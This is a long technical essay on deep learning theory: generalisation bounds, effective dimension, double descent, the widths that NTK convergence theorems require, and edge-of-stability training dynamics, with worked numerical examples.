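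If the labels are +1 or −1 at random, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the inverses of the eigenvalues of H. Each diagonal entry of H is ½, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2 and the sum of their inverses is at least 2n. The penalty is then about 2 or more, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. If the labels instead line up with a single eigenvector whose eigenvalue is n/20, yᵀH⁻¹y is 20, and the penalty for 10,000 examples is about 6 percentage points.

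This formula doesn't include the width, but the theorem's conditions require a very wide network. For networks that meet those conditions, the flatness is a real property of training, since making them wider hardly changes the function they learn. At ordinary widths, the distance can change with width. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the hidden layer's distance from its starting weights fell as the network got wider. A flat bound can match the results for very wide networks, where extra width makes no difference, but it cannot explain the improvement from widening smaller ones.

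### A bound that shrinks

Neyshabur and colleagues built their own bound from two numbers for each hidden unit. The unit's capacity, β, is the distance that its incoming weights moved during training. Its impact, α, is the length of its outgoing weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the main part of the penalty is proportional to

sum over hidden units of α·β

divided by the margin and by √n. A second part involves the starting weights. Earlier norm-based proofs multiplied together limits for whole layers, which is how they picked up extra factors of the width.

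The penalty is a sum over h units, so it would grow with h if each unit's contribution stayed the same. It shrinks because α and β both fell faster than 1/√h in measurements of trained networks. If each fell like h^−0.6, for example, the sum would fall like h^−0.2, and a network 256 times as wide would have about a third of the penalty. If each fell exactly like 1/√h, the penalty would stay constant.

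This was the only bound they compared that kept decreasing all the way to 100 million parameters. The others fell at first and then rose. They also proved a matching lower limit on Rademacher complexity, so no proof can do much better for the set of all networks whose units have these capacities and impacts.

The bound has a further term, √(h/n), because the proof has to cover every possible combination of capacities and impacts in advance, and the number of combinations grows with the number of units. The paper describes this term as small in the range tested. With 32,768 units and 50,000 examples, however, it comes to 81 percentage points before logarithmic factors, so it is small only relative to the main term, which is already vacuous. A second theorem removes the √(h/n) term but has a larger main term.

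The result is therefore consistent with experiment on width, but the bound is vacuous. It also covers only one hidden layer and doesn't explain why training finds networks in which each unit does so little. According to the abstract of the published version, *The role of over-parametrization in generalization of neural networks*, the agreement with test error is limited to the network sizes in the experiments, and the bound "could partly explain" the improvement in generalization as networks grow.

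Compression bounds can also shrink as the network grows. According to Wilson, the bounds of Lotfi's group follow the second descent of the double descent curve, where larger networks have a similar training error to smaller ones but compress to fewer bits.

### What should we count instead of parameters?

It is easy to add parameters to a model without changing how it behaves. For example, a model whose prediction depends only on the sum of its million weights behaves like a model with one parameter.

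Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived an older measure that allows for this, effective dimension. It starts from the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. The table of second derivatives, or Hessian, has one eigenvalue for each of P directions, and a large eigenvalue means that moving the weights in that direction quickly raises the loss. For a chosen constant z,

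effective dimension = sum over directions of λ/(λ + z)

where λ is the eigenvalue. With z = 1, an eigenvalue of 100 adds 0.99, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.5, and an eigenvalue of 0.01 adds 0.01. The total is roughly the number of directions that the data have pinned down. For linear models with more parameters than examples, Maddox and colleagues proved that the data determine at most n directions and leave the other P − n as uncertain as they were before training.

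In experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, both the effective dimension and the test loss fell as the width increased beyond the point of near-zero training loss. Further experiments varied width and depth together in other convolutional networks that also fitted the training data. Wide, shallow networks had a high effective dimension and a high test loss, while both were lower in deeper networks.

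Effective dimension has no theorem of its own that turns it into a guarantee. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that it is meaningful only for comparing networks with low training loss and the same parameterisation. The rescaling argument used earlier against norm-based measures also applies to it. If multiplying all of a network's weights by 10 leaves its outputs unchanged, the multiplication divides every eigenvalue by 100, so a direction that counted as 0.99 then counts as 0.5.

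Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent is surprising partly because of how people draw the horizontal axis. Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent in decision trees. A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so they added leaves up to that limit and then averaged more and more trees. When Curth's group varied the two separately, adding leaves gave the usual U-shaped error curve, and adding trees never raised the error. The peak came exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

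In linear regression, the minimum-norm rule changes the effect of adding features once P exceeds n. Curth and colleagues proved that the method is then equivalent to a two-step procedure. It first finds n combinations of the features from the inputs alone, then fits n weights to those combinations. Features beyond the first n never add a fitted weight, but they improve the combinations. By alternating between adding fitted weights and adding features without new weights, the group produced curves with several peaks, some well away from P = n.

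Curth and colleagues also counted effective parameters in a different way. A linear regression, a tree or a nearest-neighbour method predicts by taking a weighted sum of the n training labels. Their count is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs and multiplied by n. A method that averages the k nearest neighbours gets n/k. An ordinary regression with P < n parameters gets about P on its training inputs. As P grows past n, the count stays at n on the training inputs but falls on new ones. When they plotted test error against the count for new inputs, the double-descent curves became ordinary U-shaped curves.

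Double descent can occur only when we measure error at new inputs. If we measure it at the training inputs with freshly drawn noisy labels, every model that fits the training data exactly makes the same predictions and so has the same error. Classical statistics often studied error at the training inputs, which may be one reason double descent went unnoticed for so long.

The two measures conflict in linear regression. Curth and colleagues object that the effective dimension of Maddox and colleagues doesn't fall there once P exceeds n, and a short calculation supports them. The non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ, where X holds the training features. Adding a feature adds a positive semidefinite matrix to XXᵀ, so none of its eigenvalues can decrease. With z fixed, the effective dimension therefore cannot fall. Wilson shows it falling for a linear model,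 so something else must change with P in that case, such as the scale of the features.

Curth and colleagues restricted their claim to models other than deep networks, and it is still an open question whether deep double descent also mixes two ways of adding parameters. Their case against raw parameter counts is still strong, because the peak could not be located from the count even in the models where double descent is best understood.

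One recent bound builds a count of this kind into a theorem for deep networks. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Shaojie Li and Yunbei Xu limit the gap for fully connected networks, up to constants, logarithms and some simplification, by

√( (1/n) · sum over layers of (width in + width out) · d )

where d is the effective dimension of the features entering the layer, meaning the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. This resembles a parameter count for the part of each layer that the data use, because a table of weights with rank d has about d × (width in + width out) free numbers.

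The formula still includes the width, so the bound grows unless d falls at least as fast as the width rises. Li and Xu report that it does. Their measure decreased as networks grew, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension near zero. Dimensions this low are necessary because, with 50,000 examples, a single layer with 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and d = 10 is enough on its own for a penalty of about 64 percentage points.

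Without further conditions, the theorem uses features from the unknown data distribution as well as from the training set. Calculating the bound from training data alone requires the two sets of features to be similar in a specific sense, and the paper does not establish when they are.

### Why might larger networks need fewer bits?

A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one if the output weights of its extra units are zero, so a description of the narrow network also describes the wide one, apart from a few bits that specify the width. The shortest description of a good network therefore need not grow with size beyond those few bits, but this doesn't show that training finds a network with such a short description.

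Wilson makes the stronger claim that larger networks take less memory to store after training than smaller ones. He argues that adding parameters increases the share of the space occupied by flat solutions, whose weights can move a long way without raising the loss. If each weight can vary over half of its possible range in a flat solution and a quarter of it in a sharp one, the flat region is about 1,000 times larger with 10 weights and about 10³⁰ times larger with 100. Training is then much more likely to end up in the flat region.

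This shows why large networks might end up at flat solutions rather than sharp ones, but it doesn't show that the total number of bits falls. In the example, the flat solution takes one bit per weight, so its description still gets longer as the network grows. For the total to fall, the extra weights must also reduce the precision the existing ones need, or leave some of them with no effect.

His evidence that this happens is mostly indirect: the lower effective dimension of wide networks, the better compression in the second descent, and Micah Goldblum and colleagues' finding that larger language models tend to generate simpler sequences. The last result is about the models' outputs, and a model with simple outputs does not necessarily compress to a short file.

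### Language models with fewer parameters than tokens

Much of this discussion assumes that a network has enough parameters to fit all its data, but many language models don't. The models that Finzi and colleagues studied had about 20 training tokens per parameter. They are not over-parameterised if each token counts as an example, but they have hundreds of times more parameters than examples if each document counts as one. Documents are the units closest to being independent. Either way, the models are far from fitting their data exactly, with a typical training loss of about 2 nats per token.

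The question about size also changes, because larger models get proportionally more data. Even a plain parameter count then gives a penalty that neither grows nor shrinks. Let C be the number of nats needed to describe the model, divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound adds four terms to the training loss:

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + the loss caused by rounding the weights

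Σ measures how much the losses on individual tokens vary around their expected values under the model's predictions. With three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C is about 1/9, and the terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. Together they add 1.8 nats to a training loss of 2, compared with a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing.

Finzi and colleagues calculated the bound for the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest because it failed when rounded to four bits per parameter. Their fitted formula for Σ falls from about 0.75 for the smallest model to 0.31 at 7 billion parameters, which lowers the second term from 0.28 to 0.12 nats. The rounding loss also falls. But the bound on the gap improves with scale only through these smallest terms, because the first and third terms, which together come to about 2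 nats at four bits, stay the same.

To shrink the large terms, the group tried to measure how much information a model learns in training, regardless of its number of parameters. Their estimate comes from a thought experiment in which a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, using the current model's predictions to shorten the message, and both then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total length of the message, minus the length needed to send the same text using the finished model, is an estimate of the information in the model. It equals the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

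For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per token fell as the models got larger. Counting four bits per parameter still gave a tighter bound for every Pythia model, and the estimate would become tighter only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The estimate is also not a strict limit, because it assumes the finished model gives the shortest possible encoding of the text. Finzi and colleagues say that it derives low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining that shape.

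## What does a convergence theorem that requires a very wide network show?

Network size affects the penalty in a generalisation bound, whereas a convergence theorem guarantees that gradient descent will bring the training loss to zero if the network is wide enough. In the theorem of Du and colleagues, the required width grows with n⁶, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, n⁶ is about 10²⁸ units. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units fitted 50,000 random labels. The theorem is true, but what we can learn from it about ordinary networks depends on why the proof requires so much width.

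### The neural tangent kernel argument

Take a network with one hidden layer of h units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√h) × sum over units of v·σ(w·x)

Here w is the list of a unit's incoming weights, v is its outgoing weight, which starts at +1 or −1, and σ is the non-linear operation. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the n training examples. For simplicity, the proof assumes that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, so the weights move smoothly. The proof has five steps.

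1. Let r be the list of the n errors. Calculus shows that r changes at the rate −K·r, where K is an n-by-n table. The entry of K for two examples measures how much a training step that corrects the first also changes the output on the second. This table is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.
2. If K never changed, the loss would shrink at least as fast as e^(−2λt), where t is the training time and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K.
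3. At the start, K is an average of h random tables, one for each unit. In a wide network it is therefore close to its expected value, which depends on the inputs but not on the labels. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected table.
4. Because the output is divided by √h, each unit has little influence on it, and the gradient for that unit's weights is small. If the errors shrink exponentially, no unit ever travels further than a distance proportional to √n·‖r‖/(λ√h), where ‖r‖ is the length of the initial list of errors.
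5. Such small movements hardly change K. If h is large enough, the smallest eigenvalue never falls below half its starting value, and the loss goes on shrinking exponentially.

An example with two training inputs shows how a small eigenvalue of K slows training. Suppose K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, because the two inputs are very similar. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The average of the two errors shrinks like e^(−1.9t), but their difference shrinks only like e^(−0.1t) and is still 37 per cent of its original size at t = 10. The network quickly learns what the two examples have in common but takes much longer to learn how they differ. If the two inputs were identical, the smallest eigenvalue would be zero and the difference would never shrink.

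Step 4 assumes that the errors shrink, which requires K to stay nearly fixed, which in turn follows from step 4. The proof avoids this apparent circularity by considering the first moment at which some unit reaches the edge of its permitted region. Up to that moment K was stable and the errors were shrinking, so by step 4 every unit is still strictly inside its region at that moment. This is a contradiction, so no unit ever reaches the edge.

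### Five thousand trillion units for 16 examples

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, such as tanh, and its only assumption about the data is that λ₀ is positive. If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the loss at time t is at most e^(−λ₀t/2) times its initial value.

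Zhu also calculated the width the theorem requires. For 16 examples of 8 numbers each, drawn at random from a sphere, λ₀ is about 0.05 to 0.07, and the required width is between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion hidden units. For 32 examples of 16 numbers each, the required width is between 10 and 55 quadrillion.

The definitions in the Lean code show where this number comes from. With Zhu's settings, the condition that keeps K stable is

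h > 672² × n⁴/λ₀⁴

For n = 16, n⁴ is 65,536, and for λ₀ = 0.05, 1/λ₀⁴ is 160,000. Their product is about 10¹⁰, and the constants multiply it by 672², or about 450,000. The number of examples, the small eigenvalue and the constants therefore each account for roughly five of the fifteen powers of ten.

The 672 is the product of three worst-case factors: 12 for how far a unit can move, 14 for how much K can change when the units move, and 4 because K may lose only a quarter of λ₀ during training. The proof bounds movement in terms of √h, so the required width grows with the square of each factor, and halving any one of them would cut the width to a quarter. Even if better estimates removed the constants, the formula would still require ten billion units to fit 16 examples.

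At ordinary widths, the theorem's limit on how far a unit's weights move gives no information. With n = 16 and λ₀ = 0.05, the limit is 3,840/√h, where h is the number of units. For 1,000 units that is about 121, whereas a unit's starting weight vector has a length of about 2.8. At the width the theorem requires, the limit is about 0.00006.

Formalising the proof also showed that step 3 asked for more width than it needed. The step uses an inequality for averages of random tables, and Zhu had to state explicitly in Lean which variance estimate went into it. The usual estimate was much too pessimistic. With 16 examples, a sharper, long-known estimate reduces the width needed for step 3's accuracy from between 33 and 61 million units to between 0.5 and 1.4 million. Zhu has not yet added this improvement to the main theorem, and it would not change the total width required, because keeping K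 stable takes far more width than step 3.

### From n²⁴ to n

The first theorems for deep networks needed even more width. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that gradient descent and SGD can train ReLU networks of any depth L to fit any training set without duplicate inputs. The width must exceed a polynomial in n, L and 1/φ, where φ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. They did not try to keep the polynomial small, and attributed most of its size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU function.

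Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, give that polynomial as n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ and reduce it to n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ for the same kind of network. They do this by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient, which guarantees that the loss falls faster, and by estimating the length of the weights' path more carefully.

The exponents in these conditions are not directly comparable, because λ₀ can shrink polynomially as n grows. Zou and Gu showed that λ₀ is at least a constant times φ/n². If λ₀ is that small, the n⁶/λ₀⁴ of Du and colleagues becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴, which is worse than Zou and Gu's n⁸/φ⁴.

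Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, stated their condition in parameters instead of units. For one hidden layer of smooth units and n training inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the theorem requires the number of parameters to exceed a constant times n². If the constant is 1, 50,000 examples require 2.5 billion parameters, or about 800,000 units if each input has 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10. The same calculation for ReLU units gives about 660 billion parameters. The theorem covers only shallow networks with fixed output weights. In the paper's experiments, a constant multiple of n parameters was enough.

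Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the required width for deep networks to n²L by training a surrogate in place of a ReLU network. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and training can switch it. In the surrogate, a second random network fixes which units are on for each example throughout training. After training, one can convert the surrogate into an ordinary ReLU network that gives the same outputs on the training examples. The theorem therefore guarantees that this procedure finds a ReLU network that fits the data, but it does not cover ordinary training of a ReLU network.

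Noy and colleagues calculated that a network with 1,001 layers would need 10¹⁷² parameters to satisfy Zou and Gu's condition on ImageNet. Their own condition would require about 10³³, while the largest network they knew of had about 10¹¹.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, almost removed n from the condition. They considered two categories and one hidden layer of ReLU units. For an average training loss of ε and a failure probability of about δ, their condition is

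h ≥ 65,536 × ( √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε) )² / γ⁸

The margin γ, which cannot exceed ½, measures how clearly the infinitely wide network's kernel separates the two categories. If γ stays the same, going from 1,000 to 50,000 examples raises the required width by only 13 per cent. But with ε = δ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the required width is about 2 billion units at the largest possible margin and 8 × 10¹⁴ at a margin of 0.1.

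For random labels, γ can fall to the order of 1/√n, and then 1/γ⁸ grows like n⁴. The theorem thus depends on the labels, unlike the theorem of Du and colleagues, but it overstates how much random labels slow training. The guaranteed number of training steps grows like 1/γ², so for random labels it can grow in proportion to n, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit. Ji and Telgarsky also derived a bound on test error, but with 50,000 examples and the largest possible margin, one of its terms is about 340 percentage points.

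The smallest condition is in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019). Apart from terms that depend on depth and input size, the number of parameters only has to exceed a constant times the product of n and the number of outputs, which is 500,000 for CIFAR-10. The paper's definition of gradient descent lets each weight have its own step size, and the proof sets the step size to zero for every layer except the last, so the hidden layers keep their random starting weights. The last hidden layer has at least n units, so the output layer has enough random features to fit n examples exactly, and finding its weights is a convex problem without bad local minima. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had avoided this case because training only the last layer "may not reflect the true power of deep learning".

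The table shows the leading term of each condition for 50,000 examples. All the values except Ji and Telgarsky's omit constants and the factors involving L, φ and λ₀, so the full requirements are usually much larger.

| Theorem | Network | Condition | For n = 50,000 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | h > n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹² units | Worst-case estimates throughout |
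| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | h > n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ units | Still a high power of n and of L |
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | h > n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 2 × 10²⁸ units | Output weights stay fixed |
| Zhu | One hidden layer, smooth | h > n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ units | Infinitely small steps |
| Noy and colleagues | Deep, surrogate | h > n²L | 3 × 10⁹ units | Units cannot switch on or off |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, smooth | P > n² | 3 × 10⁹ parameters | Output weights stay fixed |
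| Ji and Telgarsky | One hidden layer, ReLU | full formula, γ = ½ | 2 × 10⁹ units | Needs a large margin |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | Deep, smooth | P > n × outputs | 5 × 10⁵ parameters | Only the output layer learns |

### Lazy training and feature learning

In most of these proofs, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This is called lazy training, as opposed to feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the task.

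Whether training is lazy depends on how the output is scaled as well as on width. With the division by √h used above, each unit moves only about 1/√h. If we divide by h instead, each unit has to move a distance of about 1, however many units there are, so the features change even in an infinitely wide network. This limit is called the mean-field regime. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu described a scaling for deep networks, called μP, that also keeps feature learning in the infinite-width limit.

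The difference can matter a great deal. Yang and Hu trained infinitely wide networks to represent words as lists of numbers and tested them on word analogies. Accuracy was close to zero with the NTK scaling, which left the representations at their random starting values, and much higher with μP. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also point to later work on a three-layer network that achieves a result no kernel method, including any NTK, can match.

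St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, defend neural tangent kernel theory against the criticism that it leaves out feature learning. They object that Yang and Hu's analysis used a single hidden layer without a non-linear operation and inputs that had nothing in common, so the starting features had to be unrelated. With two hidden layers of ReLU units, the features of different words are correlated from the start. They also argue that many tiny changes can add up. They trained such a network on text and measured how far its last hidden layer moved. At a width of 10,000, the largest change in any single unit averaged 0.10, but the layer as a whole moved by 4.9. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6. They also proved that the similarity between the last layer's responses to two inputs changes during training, even in the infinite-width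 limit.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. If each of h units changes by 1/√h, the layer's output vector moves a distance of 1 at every width, but the norm of that vector grows like √h, so the relative change still goes to zero. The proof and the measurements concern absolute changes. The measurements are also odd for lazy networks, because the change in a single unit should shrink with width and here it grew. Networks of this size may not be lazy yet, though two widths are too few to tell. If they aren't, the experiment is evidence about large finite networks and not about the NTK limit.

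Their other, stronger defence is that the kernel gives exact predictions for networks too wide to train, so it is a useful baseline. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that such kernels often outperform finite fully connected networks, though ordinary convolutional networks usually outperform the kernels.

### Testing the conditions on real networks

A proof's intermediate conditions are often easier to check than its final width. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) checks such conditions for a theorem by Guodong Zhang, James Martens and Roger Grosse about natural gradient descent, a method that adjusts each step for how strongly the outputs respond to different changes in the weights. The theorem guarantees fast convergence if the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive at the start and the derivatives of the outputs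 with respect to the weights stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the starting point. Wenger and colleagues scaled their measure of the change in these derivatives so that any value above ½ breaks the second condition.

They began with 16 artificial examples and one hidden layer of ReLU units, a case the theorem covers. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at about 500 units, so a modest width satisfied the first condition. The second condition failed at every width they tried, up to 10 million units. According to the theory, the change in the derivatives shrinks only like h^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the width. Networks with three and five layers also failed. For a WideResNet, a convolutional network that people use in practice, the measure was many orders of magnitude above ½ on 400 CIFAR-10 images, and it got worse with more images.

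The theorem therefore does not apply to these networks, but they may still train well. Wenger and colleagues tested the derivatives at random points at the edge of the permitted region. One bad point breaks the condition, but training might never go near that point. The condition also concerns natural gradient descent, and ordinary gradient descent may succeed without it.

Another of their experiments did track the weights during training. Networks that learn several tasks in turn tend to forget the earlier ones, and some researchers had suggested that wide networks forget less because their training is lazy. In networks with one hidden layer learning to recognise rotated digits, greater width reduced both forgetting and how far the weights moved relative to their initial size. In WideResNets that trained to high accuracy on each task, the weights still moved a long way even at widths beyond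 those in normal use, and extra width did not reduce forgetting.

Relying on the theory outside its range can also lead to bad algorithms. In one type of sequential decision problem, an algorithm uses a network to predict the reward of each action and sometimes tries uncertain actions to learn more. NTK theory supplies a formula for how much to explore. At practical widths, the formula's value grew so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time, and it often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant picked by hand worked best, and the paper that introduced the algorithm also used a constant in its experiments.

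Wenger and colleagues limit their conclusion to the NTK scaling. They did not test μP, and they accept that theory may describe wider networks or networks with a different scaling quite well.

### Four readings of a width condition

When a network is narrower than a theorem requires, there are four ways to understand the condition.

- It is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem proves that wide networks train, which implies nothing about narrow ones.
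- It is an artefact of the proof. The kernel argument already works at much smaller widths, but the estimates are too loose to show it.
- It marks a different regime. Narrower networks train too, but their features change on the way, so the kernel argument is not the reason for their success.
- It reflects a real effect of width. Narrower networks train more slowly, or fail.

To separate them, one can train networks of several widths on the same data and record the final training loss and how much K changes from the start of training to the end, relative to its initial size. The step size needs tuning at each width, because a badly chosen one could make a narrow network fail for reasons unrelated to its width.

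| Does the narrower network reach a low loss? | Does K stay nearly fixed? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Artefact of the proof |
| Yes | No | Different regime |
| No, or only much more slowly | Either | Real effect of width |

A "yes" in the first column shows that the condition is not necessary, and for the high powers of n nobody doubts this. Kawaguchi and Huang trained an 18-layer network with 11 million parameters to nearly zero training loss on 50,000 images of random noise with random labels. For a data set of that size, the n⁸ in earlier conditions is about 4 × 10³⁷.

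Later work gives good evidence that much of the required width was an artefact of the proofs. Zou and Gu cut the requirement from n²⁴ to n⁸ without changing the network or the training method. Wenger and colleagues found a clearly positive eigenvalue at about 500 units with 16 examples, while the corresponding step in Zhu's theorem requires about 200 million units. The two used different types of unit and different data, however. Better estimates can reduce the width only so far, because Ji and Telgarsky proved that the starting features of a finite network cannot separate the data, as their type of proof requires, unless the width grows as some power of 1/γ.

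The evidence suggests that the convolutional networks people use train outside the lazy regime, because the WideResNets reached high accuracy while their weights moved a long way. A tighter version of the kernel argument would not explain this, since the argument depends on the weights staying close to their initial values. For shallow networks on simple tasks, the same experiments suggest that training does become lazy as width grows. Within one proof, the width needed to make the smallest eigenvalue positive may be mostly an artefact, while the width needed to keep K stable may mark the boundary of the lazy regime.

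Width, or at least the number of parameters, also has real effects. Kawaguchi and Huang proved that for any network with fewer parameters than n times the number of outputs, there is some set of targets it cannot fit to arbitrary accuracy with weights of limited size. The result concerns exact numerical targets, and smaller networks can still label every example correctly. Wider networks also trained faster in experiments by Du and colleagues, and width affects test error, which most of these theorems do not address.

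Noy and colleagues found a sharper effect on an artificial problem. Both ordinary ReLU networks and their surrogates reached zero loss at a width of n²L but not at smaller powers of n²L, which led them to suggest that their condition might be tight. It can't be tight in general, because for the 18-layer network of Kawaguchi and Huang, n²L is 45 billion units per layer, and the whole network has only 11 million parameters.

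## Do training theorems hold at the step sizes people use?

A network can be wide enough for a convergence theorem and still not be covered by it, because the theorem also limits the step size. The limit comes from a calculation with a single weight.

### The step-size condition

Take the loss ½·a·w², where w is the weight and a is the curvature. The slope at w is a·w, so a step of gradient descent with step size η takes w to

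w − η·a·w = (1 − η·a)·w

Each step of size η multiplies the weight by 1 − η·a, where a is the curvature. The weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so a must be below 2/η. With a curvature of 20, the step size must be below 0.1. At 0.09 the factor is −0.8, and after ten steps the weight is about 11 per cent of its starting size. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step and is about six times its starting size after ten steps.

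For a network, we compare 2/η with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. Researchers call this the sharpness, but we call it the curvature to avoid confusion with the different sharpness measure that Jiang and colleagues tested. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η.

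Convergence proofs usually use the same threshold through a result called the descent lemma. A step of size η down a slope of length g lowers the loss by η·g² if the slope stays constant. If the curvature is at most ℓ, the change in slope along the way costs at most ½·ℓ·η²·g². Therefore

new loss ≤ old loss − η·(1 − ηℓ/2)·g²

If ℓ is below 2/η, every step lowers the loss, and a proof can add up the decreases. The lemma doesn't guarantee a decrease when ℓ is above 2/η, so the loss may rise.

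### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the curvature of the loss while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01. The curvature rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate in the direction of greatest curvature, and about 215 steps later the training loss spiked.

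A quadratic loss would have diverged from there. Instead, the curvature stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small language model. When they cut the step size partway through a run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300, the curvature immediately began rising again and stopped at the new threshold.

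Smaller steps would avoid the edge but make training very slow. When VGG, a standard convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a step size of 0.16.

The usual proof that the loss falls at every step therefore does not apply to these runs. Its condition on the curvature fails, and the loss does not fall at every step. Cohen and colleagues list the theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues among those that assert this steady decrease. That theorem is still true, because it assumes a small step size and a very wide network. These two assumptions are connected, because the curvature rose less in wider networks. In the lazy regime it hardly changes, so a step size that is stable at the start remains stable.

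The exact threshold applies only to full-batch training. With SGD, the curvature does not always settle at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches both lead to lower curvature.

### Why the loss does not blow up

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains that the quadratic picture leaves out how curvature changes from place to place in a real loss. When the weights swing widely along the direction of highest curvature, the gradient gains an extra term, proportional to the square of the swing, that pushes them towards lower curvature. Once the curvature drops below 2/η, the swings die down.

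Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with a loss of two weights, e^(−p)·q². The curvature in the q direction is 2e^(−p), so it falls as p grows. One step of gradient descent gives

new p = p + η·e^(−p)·q²

new q = q·(1 − 2η·e^(−p))

The table follows these formulas with η = 1, for which the threshold is 2, starting from p = −0.2 and q = 0.1.

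| Step | Curvature in the q direction | q | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.34 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 1.82 | −0.36 | 0.120 |
| 6 | 1.62 | 0.30 | 0.072 |
| 9 | 1.46 | −0.04 | 0.001 |

The loss rises tenfold in four steps. By then q is large enough to push p up quickly, so the curvature drops below 2 and the loss falls sharply. In a neural network, the ordinary slope of the loss usually pushes the curvature up again, so the cycle repeats.

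Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of another method that lowers the loss while keeping the curvature at or below 2/η, where η is the step size. They checked the conditions numerically on standard networks. The proof covers only one unstable direction at a time, whereas networks often have several, and it doesn't establish how fast the loss falls.

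### What theorists have proved instead of steady decrease

Later work either describes real networks accurately without a full proof, or proves convergence for much simpler models.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out the oscillations in the weights to derive a smooth path, the central flow. This path follows the slope downhill but keeps the curvature at or below 2/η, where η is the step size. The paper proves that the loss never rises along this path. The measured training loss is higher than the loss along the central flow because the weights bounce between the walls of a valley while the flow runs along its floor. The theory also predicts the size of this difference.

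The steady decrease therefore reappears, but in a quantity that training curves don't show. The proof covers only the central flow. The evidence linking the flow to gradient descent is an informal argument and experiments in which the flow stayed close to the real weights for several kinds of network. The flow was less accurate at very large step sizes and sometimes with the cross-entropy loss, and it covers only full-batch training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which Jeremy Cohen co-wrote, favours this kind of theory, which aims to predict typical behaviour accurately rather than to give worst-case bounds.

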